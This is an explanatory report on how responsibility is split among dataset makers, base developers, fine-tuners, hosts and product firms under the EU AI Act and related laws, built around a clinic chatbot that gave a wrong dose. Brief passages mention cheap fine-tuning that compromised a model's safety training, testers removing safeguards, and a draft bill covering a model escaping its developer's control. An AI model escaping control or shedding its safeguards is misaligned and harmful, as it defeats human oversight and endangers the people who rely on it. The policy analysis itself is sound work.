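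The duties start in stages. In July 2026, the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Fines for those providers; duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system |
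| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking of AI output, for generative systems already on sale before August |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also test a model or order its recall. Recalling an open-weight model can only stop the developer from distributing it further.

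### Who counts as the provider

The model rules cover general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which others can build into many products. The Act sets no numerical threshold, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest counting a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, or single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission will follow them when it enforces the Act.

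A party that develops a model and uploads it to somebody else's repository is still the provider. Uploading the model counts as placing it on the market, and the model carries the developer's name, so the host doesn't become the provider. When several organisations develop a model together, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the whole consortium, and the Commission assesses each case separately.

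Giving a model away doesn't exempt anyone either, because the definition covers supply "whether in return for payment or free of charge", as long as it is part of a commercial activity. A company that publishes weights to attract business customers probably meets that test, and a hobbyist who uploads a merge for fun probably doesn't. It is less clear whether the university does. The Commission explains in a footnote that it dropped some research models by academic groups and non-profits from its reference examples because they didn't represent the models that should be in scope. This suggests that the Commission will be lenient towards universities, but doesn't guarantee it.

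A firm that has never trained a model can also become a model's provider. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from the distribution and use of its model, and another firm still builds the model into a product for the EU market, that firm becomes the model's provider. The clinic's supplier could therefore have to document how the company trained its model, even if the supplier never saw the terms excluding the EU.

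### What an open release still owes

Providers of open-source models get an exemption from some of the duties, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

| Duty | Other general-purpose models | Qualifying open-source models | All models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for firms that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
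| A representative in the EU, if the provider is elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| A policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testing for and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The second row is the problem for the clinic, because the exemption removes the duty to inform firms like the clinic's supplier. The Act justifies this on the grounds that an open release is already transparent if its weights, architecture and usage information are public. The usage information must at least cover the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of building it into a product. A provider could arguably meet the limitations requirement with a phrase as vague as the volunteers' "may contain errors".

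To qualify, a licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. It does not qualify if it bans commercial use or requires a separate licence above a certain number of users, as Meta's Llama 3.1 licence does above 700 million monthly users. The guidelines are less clear about restrictions on use. One paragraph allows only restrictions on attribution and on the terms for redistribution. A later one accepts proportionate, safety-oriented limits on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A developer could argue that the later paragraph permits a ban on using the model for unsupervised dosage advice, although a licence with that ban would not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition.

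The provider also must not make money from access to the model. The Commission counts paid hosting as monetisation if there is no other way to get the model. It treats collecting personal data the same way unless the data serves only the model's security. This complicates asking downloaders for contact details to warn them about faults. The Commission accepts user verification as a safety measure, but a notice about a wrong dose may not count as "security", and a provider who also used the addresses for marketing would lose the exemption.

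The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate other models that are equally capable or influential. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model is less capable than expected for that amount of training, but not that safeguards make it safe, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way to manage the risk after classification. This approach suits open-weight models because others can remove their safeguards.

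The threshold can miss capable models made by distillation, which trains a new model on an older model's answers. The developer has to count the computing power used to generate those answers if they aren't public, but not the computing power used to train the older model. A distilled model can therefore learn from a model above the threshold and stay well below it.

### The one-third rule

The university, the hobbyist and thousands of others change models that somebody else released. The AI Act recognises that they may create new models, but doesn't specify when they become providers. The European Commission suggests that a modifier becomes one if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. For many language models, the guidelines approximate training compute as

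C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Suppose that the company's base model has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, and that the university's dialogues come to one billion tokens.

| Quantity | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Threshold for becoming a provider | One third of that | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
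| The university's fine-tuning | 6 × 70 billion × 1 billion | 4.2 × 10²⁰ |

The university used 1/5,000 of the threshold amount. Under the hardware assumptions in the guidelines' examples, its fine-tuning would take about 236 hours on one high-end graphics chip, and reaching the threshold would take about 1.2 million hours.

If the university doesn't know and can't estimate how much computing power the company used, a substitute threshold applies. For a model without systemic risk, this is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²². That is 63 times lower than the real threshold in this example, but the university would still be far below it.

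The hobbyist's contribution hardly registers. Averaging two sets of weights involves no training, and neither does storing them with less precision.

The guidelines have no rule for adding up changes made by different people. If 5,000 parties fine-tuned the model in turn, each on a billion tokens, they would together use as much computing power as the threshold allows, though none would come near it alone. In practice, two or three changes are enough to make a model behave very differently from the original, so a model can lose its refusals and learn a wrong dose without anyone new becoming responsible for it under the threshold.

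The European Commission deliberately set the threshold high to cover only modifications that it expects to significantly change a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It also reasons that such a large change will usually involve a lot of new data, and that the original provider couldn't have foreseen its effect on systemic risk. In its FAQ, the Commission says the "vast majority of developers" should be able to build on existing models without an excessive burden. It acknowledges in the guidelines that few modifications may meet the criterion now, and that it may change the criterion later.

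The worry about burden is reasonable, because many universities would stop publishing their fine-tuned models if each one brought a provider's full duties. But computing power is a poor measure of how a change affects safety. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) calls the result of relying on it a regulatory blind spot and cites an experiment in which ten hostile training examples, costing less than $0.20, compromised a model's safety training.

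The guidelines leave some room for such cases, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the underlying test is whether the change was significant. Someone who strips the safeguards from one of the most capable models has arguably changed its systemic risk, even if she used little computing power. The FAQ is less flexible, since it describes modifiers as becoming providers "specifically when" they exceed one third. Neither the guidelines nor the FAQ would cover the university, whose model never posed a systemic risk and now gives one wrong dose and refuses less often.

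Even if the university had crossed the threshold, its duties would have covered only its modification, as they do for any modifier. It would have had to document the added data and the changes. With a qualifying open-source release, it would have needed only a copyright policy and a summary of the dialogues. It would not have had to retest the refusals or have anyone check the doses.

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, infers that when the modifier isn't responsible for a modified model, the original provider is, even though it didn't make the change. It makes an exception if the modified model is marketed under the modifier's name or trademark. On that reading, the hobbyist might become a provider after all because she uploaded her merge under a new name, if her hobby counted as commercial. The exception could then cover a large share of derivatives,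 which would defeat the purpose of a high threshold. The more natural reading of the guidelines is that a small change leaves the modifier without duties, whatever she calls the model.

### When the product is high-risk

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems are much closer to what the clinic needs. They cover risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. According to Punzi and colleagues, the provider of the finished system is responsible for final compliance, even when someone else supplied the model.

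Whether the clinic's assistant counts as high-risk depends largely on the purpose its supplier gives it. Software intended to recommend doses would probably be a medical device that needs an independent check, which would make it high-risk. Software intended to answer questions about leaflets and opening hours might not be a medical device. The firm wrote down the second purpose, but the assistant also answers dosage questions.

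The provider's role can move from the firm to the clinic. The European Commission's *Article 25*, the current text of the Act's main provision on supply chains, lists three ways in which this happens:

- The clinic puts its own name on a system that is already high-risk, although a contract can leave the duties with the firm.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system.
- It changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk, for example by advertising the assistant as a source of dosage advice.

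The firm would then have to cooperate with the clinic. Since the July 2026 amendment, this expressly includes handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing. But the firm has no such duty if it has clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A cautious lawyer would put that statement in every contract, and the clinic would then have to do the work without the firm's help.

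Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help the provider needs. The amendment added AI models to the list of components. Suppliers of free and open-source tools and components, other than general-purpose models, are exempt. The volunteers would therefore owe the firm nothing if their dialogues count as an open component. The European Commission's *Recital 89* merely encourages people like them to publish model cards and data sheets.

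The supplier of an open general-purpose model gets no such exemption, so the text appears to require an agreement between the firm and the hobbyist. It's hard to see how that would work between strangers. If she ignores the firm's message, then under a strict reading the firm couldn't use her model in a high-risk product. That might be good for patients, but it would rule out many carefully made open models as well as careless ones.

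In June, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on supply-chain duties and substantial modification, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE. A companion paper, *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), observes that real chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the roles in the Act suggest. This is true of the clinic's chain, even though it has only one merge.

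### How people on Hugging Face refer to the Act

To find signs that model publishers are responding to these rules, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched the public cards, discussions and change records on Hugging Face for mentions of the Act. The search covered repositories created by 2 September 2026, a month after fines became possible. Two people labelled every match independently and settled their disagreements. More than half of the matches were false alarms or not in English. Many of these came up because "AIA", an abbreviation for the Act, is also the code for the Arosi language.

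| Where they searched | Approximate number searched | Relevant mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Cards | 4.2 million | 1,394 |
| Discussions | 1 million | 41 |
| Change records | More than 70 million | 132 |

Only about one card in 3,000 mentioned the Act, and 81% of the cards that did contained a statement about compliance or responsibility, usually a sentence or a short paragraph. Some owners declared that their model complied. Others told users in the EU that following the Act was their own responsibility. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues conclude that these statements focus more on who is responsible than on how to comply, which makes the claims hard to check.

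This conclusion comes from reading the statements, since the study counted claims of compliance and transfers of responsibility together. The low number of mentions is also weak evidence of law-breaking. Most of the three million models probably carry no duties under the Act, and a provider can publish a summary of its training data without naming the law that requires it.

Some owners misunderstood the Act, and nine cards included a claim that all or part of it didn't apply. One owner relied on the figure of 10²³ operations as if it were in the Act, but it comes only from the Commission's non-binding guidelines. Even if he was right that the rules for models didn't apply, someone who built a high-risk product on his model would still have duties.

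Users rarely police each other. Fifteen discussions alleged a violation, but one person had started ten of them, and other users reported that person as a spammer in three. At least one owner did respond to the Act, withdrawing the image generators Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 partly to prepare for the 2026 requirements. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues would like hosts to check automatically whether a repository needs compliance documents and to offer templates, much as GitHub warns programmers about insecure components.

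### Who pays if a child is hurt

Compensation for harm comes under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, not the AI Act. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court may presume the defect or the causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

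Suppose the pharmacist hadn't noticed and the child had taken the dose. The parent could claim against the firm because it made and sold the assistant. The firm couldn't defend itself by showing that the mistake came from a free component. The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

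The exclusion protects the university if its release is non-commercial. The hobbyist's model isn't open-source software because it has no licence, but she is probably safe too because she didn't supply it as a business. The volunteers have a further defence because a table of doses is information, which the Directive doesn't treat as a product. The company could be liable as the maker of a component, but only if its base model was defective, and that model gives the right dose.

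The firm would therefore probably pay the whole claim and be unable to recover the money under the Directive from anyone else in the chain. This gives the firm, but not the volunteers, a strong reason to hire a pharmacist before launch. Gomes similarly argues that liability in general creates incentives for businesses but does not affect non-commercial misuse.

### A lighter role for maintainers

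The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of software and connected devices, has a category that the AI Act lacks, the open-source software steward. A steward is an organisation, typically a foundation that looks after a widely used programming library, that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use without being its manufacturer. It must have a documented cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report certain vulnerabilities and incidents, but regulators can't fine it.

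A steward has fewer duties than a manufacturer but more than a volunteer, who has none. The role would help the clinic only a little. A steward must be a legal entity, so a lone hobbyist can't be one, and it must provide sustained support for software, which a group that publishes a dataset once doesn't do. It is also debatable whether a file of weights counts as software. Finally, the duties concern security, and a model can give a wrong dose without a security breach.

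The duties of commercial manufacturers are more useful here. From December 2027, a manufacturer must take care when it chooses components, including open-source ones, and keep a bill of materials. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it up the chain to whoever maintains the component, and share any fix it has developed. The firm would have to tell the hobbyist about malicious code in her model file, but not about the dose. The Act doesn't apply if the assistant is a medical device, because separate EU rules cover such devices.

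### California and China

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 concerns only catastrophic risks from the largest models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That is about 16 times what the company used in the example above. Developers of these models must publish a transparency report before releasing a new model or a substantially modified version, and must report critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a safety framework.

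The Californian law treats later fine-tuning differently from the EU guidelines. It adds up the computing power used for the original training and for any fine-tuning that the developer applies to an earlier model, so a company can't stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages. A student who fine-tunes somebody else's enormous model seems to fall outside the law, because it defines a frontier developer as one who has personally used, or intends to use, that much computing power. In both California and the EU, a small change to a powerful open model creates no new duties for the person who makes the change, unless a regulator treats it as exceptional.

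China's AI Safety Governance Framework is guidance from a national standards committee. Version 2.0, from September 2025, recognises that flaws in an open-source foundation model can spread to models built on it, which is roughly how the wrong dose reached the clinic. Because the framework is guidance, it doesn't legally require the volunteers or the university to prevent this. China's binding rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, apply mainly to those who offer a service to the public.

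The court in the AlienChat case also held the people behind the application responsible. Regulators elsewhere have taken a similar approach. Sun and colleagues describe how Italy's data protection authority stopped ChatGPT from operating there in 2023 over the personal data used to train the model. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, although the data may still have been embedded in the model. Regulators can act against a service more easily than against a set of weights, but fixing the service may leave the weights unchanged.

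### The clinic's chain under each law

The table assumes that the university and the hobbyist act non-commercially and that everyone is in the EU.

| Party | AI Act | Product Liability Directive | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | Nothing; the Act encourages a data sheet | Nothing | Nothing |
| Company | A model provider's duties, fewer if its licence qualifies | Liable only for defects in its own model | Possibly a manufacturer's duties, if weights count as software |
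| University | Probably nothing | Nothing | Nothing, unless it supports the software over time |
| Hobbyist | Probably nothing, unless the assistant becomes high-risk | Nothing | Nothing |
| Host | Nothing as a mere host | Nothing for a model it only stores | Nothing for a model it only stores |
| Firm | Must ensure parents know they are talking to AI and mark the output; full high-risk duties from August 2028 if the assistant is a medical device | Liable to the injured child | A manufacturer's duties, unless the assistant is a medical device |
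| Clinic | A provider's duties if it turns the assistant into a high-risk system | Nothing, unless it presents the assistant as its own product | Nothing, unless it sells the assistant under its own name |

California's law adds no duties to any row of the table, because no model in the chain is large enough for the law to apply. The Chinese framework would add none either, because it is only advisory.

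The volunteers and the host have no duties under any of these laws. The university and the hobbyist probably have none either, as long as the assistant isn't high-risk. Yet the university, the hobbyist and the volunteers introduced the wrong dose, weakened the refusals and passed the result on. The company has the most paperwork, but it covers a model that gives the right dose. The firm carries nearly all the liability. As a business that builds on a general-purpose model, it has the right under the Act to complain to the AI Office about a model's provider, but the company is the only party in this chain that it could clearly complain about.

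## Ways of spreading responsibility, compared

If a child had swallowed the wrong dose, the clinic's supplier would probably have paid for an error it didn't make, while the volunteers who made it had no legal duties at all. Lawyers, engineers and campaigners have proposed several other divisions. Five questions help to compare them, and the answers can differ from one hazard to the next:

- Does somebody own the hazard?
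- Can the owner do something about it?
- Does the owner have the information to know when to act?
- Can other people reach the owner?
- Can the owner bear the cost?

At present the firm is responsible for the wrong dose. It can block dosage questions, be reached by phone and buy insurance, and it lacks only the information. The volunteers also lack the information, and they can't afford a pharmacist. Reed and colleagues cite Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor's argument that accountability is coherent only if the responsible party has both knowledge and control at the same time, and nobody in the clinic's chain has both for the wrong dose.

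### Duties before harm and liability after it

A duty to have a pharmacist read the dose table applies even if no child ever takes the drug, while liability arises only after a child is injured. A duty fixes the precaution in advance and needs an authority to check that people comply. Liability lets the firm choose the cheapest precaution that works, but it needs a victim who can work out what went wrong and find a defendant with money. It therefore does little to influence volunteers, who have no money to lose, or to prevent a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

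Voluntary risk frameworks can also affect liability. A court deciding a negligence claim asks what a reasonable party would have done, so it may consider a framework even if no law required anyone to follow it.

Legislators often pursue duties and liability separately. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes two American proposals released on the same day. A House Democrat wanted to make it easier for injured people to sue AI developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented a framework for catastrophic risks. The EU imposes detailed duties but withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the resulting gaps and the difficulty of assigning responsibility across the value chain.

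### The base developer answers for foreseeable derivatives

Release can't be undone, so the base developer is the last party that can stop a dangerous model from spreading. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that developers make critical safety decisions when they select data and train the original model, so the model's safety is largely fixed by the time the weights are released. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that developers understand the risks of their systems best, and favours holding them liable even when nobody can prove that they could have foreseen a specific dangerous capability.

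The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, has drafted a model bill that would make developers of frontier models strictly liable, meaning that they would have to pay for harm even if they had been careful. Victims would have six years to sue after discovering an injury. The bill would also void contracts that make somebody else cover the developer's losses, which could affect terms like the indemnity clause in Meta's Llama licences.

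A companion bill on product liability, also from the Future of Life Institute (2026), would judge a model by what it can do "whether through initial design or subsequent fine-tuning". A developer couldn't escape the law by arguing that a dangerous ability appeared only after someone else fine-tuned the model.

Critics reply that this would end open release. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, prompted the same argument. Reason magazine objected that the bill made developers liable for harmful modifications by others without specifying which safeguards would be enough. A cautious developer would keep its weights private. In the clinic's chain, the university would have had no model to fine-tune, and the firm would have had to rent one.

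The word "foreseeable" partly answers this objection. The company could have expected somebody to fine-tune its model, and a law could hold it responsible for not testing how ordinary fine-tuning affects the model's refusals, but nobody could have predicted the misplaced decimal point. Strict liability removes the foreseeability limit, so if it applied to the clinic's case, the company might have to pay for an error it could have prevented only by not publishing the model.

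### The last commercial party answers

The firm chose to offer parents a chat window, and only it knows which questions they ask. It also has an address, a bank account and a contract with the clinic. EU product liability law already relies on these advantages. The family has one obvious defendant and doesn't have to reconstruct the history of a merged model.

A firm at the end of a chain is often small. Reed and colleagues note that the companies that adapt a model for a particular use tend to have less technical skill than its developer, although the harm occurs in the settings they choose. They argue that putting the whole burden on one party makes it liable for things it can neither know nor control. This also duplicates work, since every firm has to find the same errors itself.

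Insurance can partly protect small firms from large claims. Suppose one firm in a hundred faces a €200,000 claim each year. The expected annual cost is €2,000 per firm, and a small business could pay that as a premium more easily than it could survive the claim. An insurer that covers many such firms might also notice when two of them report the same wrong drug dose, and it could offer a discount to firms that have a pharmacist test their assistant. However, insurers might refuse to cover firms that use models with unknown histories.

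No insurance policy covers uses that involve no commercial party. A parent who runs the hobbyist's model on her own computer has no supplier to sue, and neither does a person harmed by someone who removed the model's refusals at home.

### Each party answers for what it controls

Dries Buytaert, who founded the website software Drupal, argues on dri.es that responsibility should follow control. Model creators would be responsible for testing and release, distributors for the origin and integrity of files, product builders for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse. Buytaert once wanted a software regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, but he now thinks the approach is a poor fit because the agency approves each drug for particular uses, and a general-purpose model has too many uses to approve this way.

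He prefers a comparison with cars. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards, and drivers must pass a test. In many US states, a bar that serves a visibly drunk customer can be liable if that customer later hurts somebody. Each rule applies to someone who could prevent an accident at a different point.

This principle is attractive, and it doesn't require much of people who have little control. But Buytaert's list of duties omits dataset makers and people who fine-tune and merge models. In the clinic's chain, those people introduced the wrong dose and weakened the refusals. The list is easy to extend to them, since the volunteers control their table and the university controls its training.

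A harder problem is that a party with control may lack knowledge, as the volunteers' table shows. When a combination of components creates a hazard, each party can truthfully say that its own part worked.

Reed and colleagues would therefore allocate responsibility by four criteria: contribution to the risk, knowledge of it, control over it, and capacity to prevent it. The business that uses the AI would remain primarily responsible. Microsoft funded the research, although the proposal would increase the responsibilities of suppliers such as Microsoft. For the wrong dose, the four criteria give this result:

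| Party | Contribution | Knowledge | Control | Capacity to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | Published the wrong number | Knew that no pharmacist had read the table | The table | A pharmacist's check, if somebody pays |
| Company | None | None | None | None |
| University | Trained a model on the table | Had read "may contain errors" | Its own model | Medical colleagues could have read the table |
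| Hobbyist | Passed the dose on | None | Her merged model | A warning on her page |
| Firm | Offered the model to parents | Knew that parents would use it | The product | Testing every drug, or blocking dosage questions |

The table would help a judge more than a volunteer, because a court can investigate who knew what after an accident and weigh it. The volunteers would want to know before publication whether they have to hire a pharmacist, and they can't work that out from four criteria without weights. Regulators could fix this with short lists of duties for each role, though the rules would then be somewhat less flexible.

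Dividing blame can also leave the victim without full compensation. Suppose a court sets the damages at €200,000 and finds the firm 50% responsible, the volunteers 25%, the university 20% and the hobbyist 5%. If each owes only its own share, and the volunteers and the hobbyist have no money, the family gets €140,000. If the law instead lets the family collect the whole sum from any one of them, the firm may have to pay €200,000 and can recover at most €40,000, from the university. Shared responsibility therefore needs a rule that decides whether the family or the firm bears the loss when others cannot pay their shares.

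### A named coordinator answers for the whole

One organisation could agree to answer for a whole project, much as a general contractor answers for the electricians and plumbers on a building site. Users would know whom to contact, and that organisation could notice hazards that no contributor's task covers. The single-actor assumption would then partly hold for the project.

Large open projects have tried spreading responsibility among many parties. Hugging Face led BigScience, which trained the language model BLOOM on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer in France. According to EleutherAI, itself an open collaboration, such projects bring together hundreds of researchers from different institutions to share resources and skills. BigScience inspired BigCode, whose governance Hughes and colleagues recorded in 2023.

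BigCode was open to outsiders but had central leadership. By May 2023, it had 675 participants from 62 countries. Anyone in the community could join a working group. Disagreements went first to the group's leader and, as a last resort, to a steering committee. One person from Hugging Face and one from the software company ServiceNow led that committee, and an agreement between the two companies set the project's terms.

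| Matter | What BigCode did | What stayed outside its control |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | ServiceNow collected public code; a working group with legal experts planned its use; programmers could ask to have theirs removed | Copies of the same code in other people's repositories |
| Personal information | 1,399 paid workers labelled examples, and a model trained on them masked names, passwords and keys | Anything the model had already learned |
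| Licence | Anyone who shares the model must pass on similar use restrictions | Whether people do so |
| Documentation | Anyone who shares a changed model must supply a model card at least as good as the original | The accuracy of those cards |
| Access | The models are open under the licence; the labelled personal data goes only to approved researchers; the unprocessed code stays with the project's stewards | Copies that people have already downloaded |

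Several of these measures would have helped the clinic. Anyone who downloaded The Stack, BigCode's dataset of source code, had to agree to replace their copy with the latest usable version and to impose the same terms on anyone they gave a copy to. The project offered a contact address for reporting bad data and planned an update every three months. It also published a search tool that shows whether a piece of generated code appears in the training data. With a similar tool for the dialogues, the firm could have searched for the wrong dose and found its source within minutes.

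BigCode also planned to stop distributing The Stack in its existing form and to restrict its use further if the project could no longer maintain it. Volunteers who publish a one-off dataset rarely have such a plan.

The division of work seems sound inside the project, but evidence from outside is less encouraging. The Stack had 50,200 downloads by May 2023, and replacing a copy of the data doesn't change a model already trained on it. Jewitt and colleagues found that the licences of applications built on BigCode's StarCoder model rarely kept its use restrictions. Before StarCoder was trained, only 44 people had asked for their code to be removed from the data, although that may partly reflect a lack of objections. None of the people BigCode interviewed about the removal procedure wanted to use it.

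Coordination was also expensive, though the two companies could afford it and wanted the model. Hughes and colleagues estimate that the companies contributed the equivalent of six full-time employees for the length of the project, and that volunteers contributed at least as much time. Labelling personal information cost $39,000.

Nobody in the clinic's chain holds that position. The hobbyist never joined a project, and the firm found her model by searching. A law that made a coordinator liable for everything downstream would also discourage anyone from volunteering. A more modest version might work, in which the university answers for the dialogues and its own fine-tune, keeps a list of derivatives whose makers choose to register, and sends those makers corrections. Pistilli and colleagues recommend that projects also discuss and write down their values before development begins, while those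 values can still influence what people build.

### Testing and upkeep as a shared expense

All the divisions so far assume the responsible party can pay for the work. Tan and colleagues doubt that this holds for much of open AI. Adversarial testing, safety training and monitoring require steady investment, which they say volunteer communities and underfunded organisations can't reliably provide. They propose public funding for the whole life of a model, and publicly accountable institutions to host and maintain it.

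They compare large open models with a lighthouse whose upkeep comes from fees on shipowners. The light is useful to every ship, but somebody has to collect the fees. The dose table has the same economics. If forty firms each spend three hours and twenty minutes having a pharmacist test their assistants, they use about 133 hours in total. Checking the table once takes ten hours, or fifteen minutes per firm. At €60 an hour, each firm's share would be €15, probably less than the cost of sending the invoice. Every firm would also benefit from the check whether or not it paid. A public body, a professional association or the host could pay the full €600 instead.

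Shared testing also has weaknesses. A mistake in a public check would affect every firm that relied on it, so the firms would still need to test their finished products. Like a model host, a public tester would probably start with the most popular models and might never test a hobbyist's merged model. A tester that reports a problem doesn't have to fix it, so someone else still needs to be responsible for the hazard.

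Experience with public support so far comes mainly from training models. BigScience, EleutherAI and the German non-profit LAION all used public supercomputers, and other developers built on the results. But Tan and colleagues also report that European countries spread their computing grants over so many national-language projects that none had enough to build a frontier model. Funding for testing could also be spread too thinly. Some of the people behind the proposal work for public AI organisations, though they acknowledge the failures.

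Companies that publish open weights also support some of this. In the July 2026 open letter on open-weight models, they asked policymakers to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks.

### The 2026 dispute over open-weight releases

That letter was part of a larger argument about who should decide whether a model's weights become public. In July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 nearly matched the performance of the best American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). US officials reportedly considered measures that could restrict American companies' use of Chinese open models.

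Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, saw a risk of regulatory capture, in which safety rules mainly protect the largest companies from competitors. Both sides agreed that a developer gives up control of a model when it releases the weights, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers a danger and supporters of open weights consider the purpose of releasing them.

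Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and many others published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026) on 24 July. By 3 August it had more than 270 signatories, including OpenAI and Google, which had joined late. The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, increase competition and free customers from dependence on a single supplier. They also argue that defenders need models as capable as those of attackers, and that many outside testers find more faults than one company. They concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace, but the letter doesn't commit them to trace or test anything, and all its requests are addressed to policymakers.

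Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement published by Anthropic. He rejected a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wrote that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing against criminals, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Instead, he wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

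He agrees with much of the letter but not with its confidence that openness helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he fears, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence against it would take years. He would leave such questions to testing. He accepts that the tests would have to be global, so China would have to take part.

The proposal's equal rules for open and closed models could stop more open releases than closed ones if testers first remove an open model's safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The open model may then fail a test that an equally capable closed model passes with its filters running.

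Opponents questioned Anthropic's motives and the effect of restrictions. *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) accused the company of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good, and noted that it had never released one. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible, but warned that restrictions could favour large AI companies and wouldn't keep sophisticated actors from getting advanced capabilities. It recommends regulating capability, risk and enforceable controls, and giving less weight to openness itself. This is close to Amodei's position, so the disagreement is partly about who should be trusted to do the testing.

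Buytaert supports open weights and would let a government block a release only if it has clear evidence that the answer to two questions is yes:

1. Would the release make catastrophic harm much easier, compared with closed models and other tools that people can already use?
2. Would blocking it meaningfully reduce the danger, without just moving access to another country or channel?

He uses "catastrophic" to mean mass casualties or something comparable. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had reached that threshold, though he expected one to eventually.

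The question about displacement is harder to satisfy. An American order couldn't have stopped Z.AI from publishing GLM-5.3 in China, so it would have failed the test however dangerous the model was. Gomes thinks displacement is likely wherever governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, such as subsidised use of monitored cloud services. His evidence is indirect. A smuggling network moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and in a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. Both cases show people getting around rules, but neither involved a ban on open weights. A rule can also be useful even if it stops only some people.

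*Beyond the Binary* proposes tiered release, which reverses the burden of proof. An uncertain case leads to publication under Buytaert's test, but to more restricted access under tiered release until the evidence improves. A wrong decision to publish is permanent, while a wrong decision to wait delays research and competition by some months. That favours caution for the few models that might cause a catastrophe, but caution would be a poor rule for the rest. Even among the ten most-downloaded text models in July 2025, some were about 400 times larger than others.

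A shared rule would also end the odd situation today in which one company may judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes a similar one with hardly any testing. Still, evidence alone may not settle the dispute. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, brought people from several sectors together to plan for responsible openness, and found them divided over whether openness is a goal in itself or a means to other goals. Someone who values openness for its own sake will ask for stronger evidence before giving it up.

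The debate has since reached the US Congress. *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (The Brussels Times, October 2026) reported on a draft bill from Anthropic that would let the government block a model that could kill or injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model.

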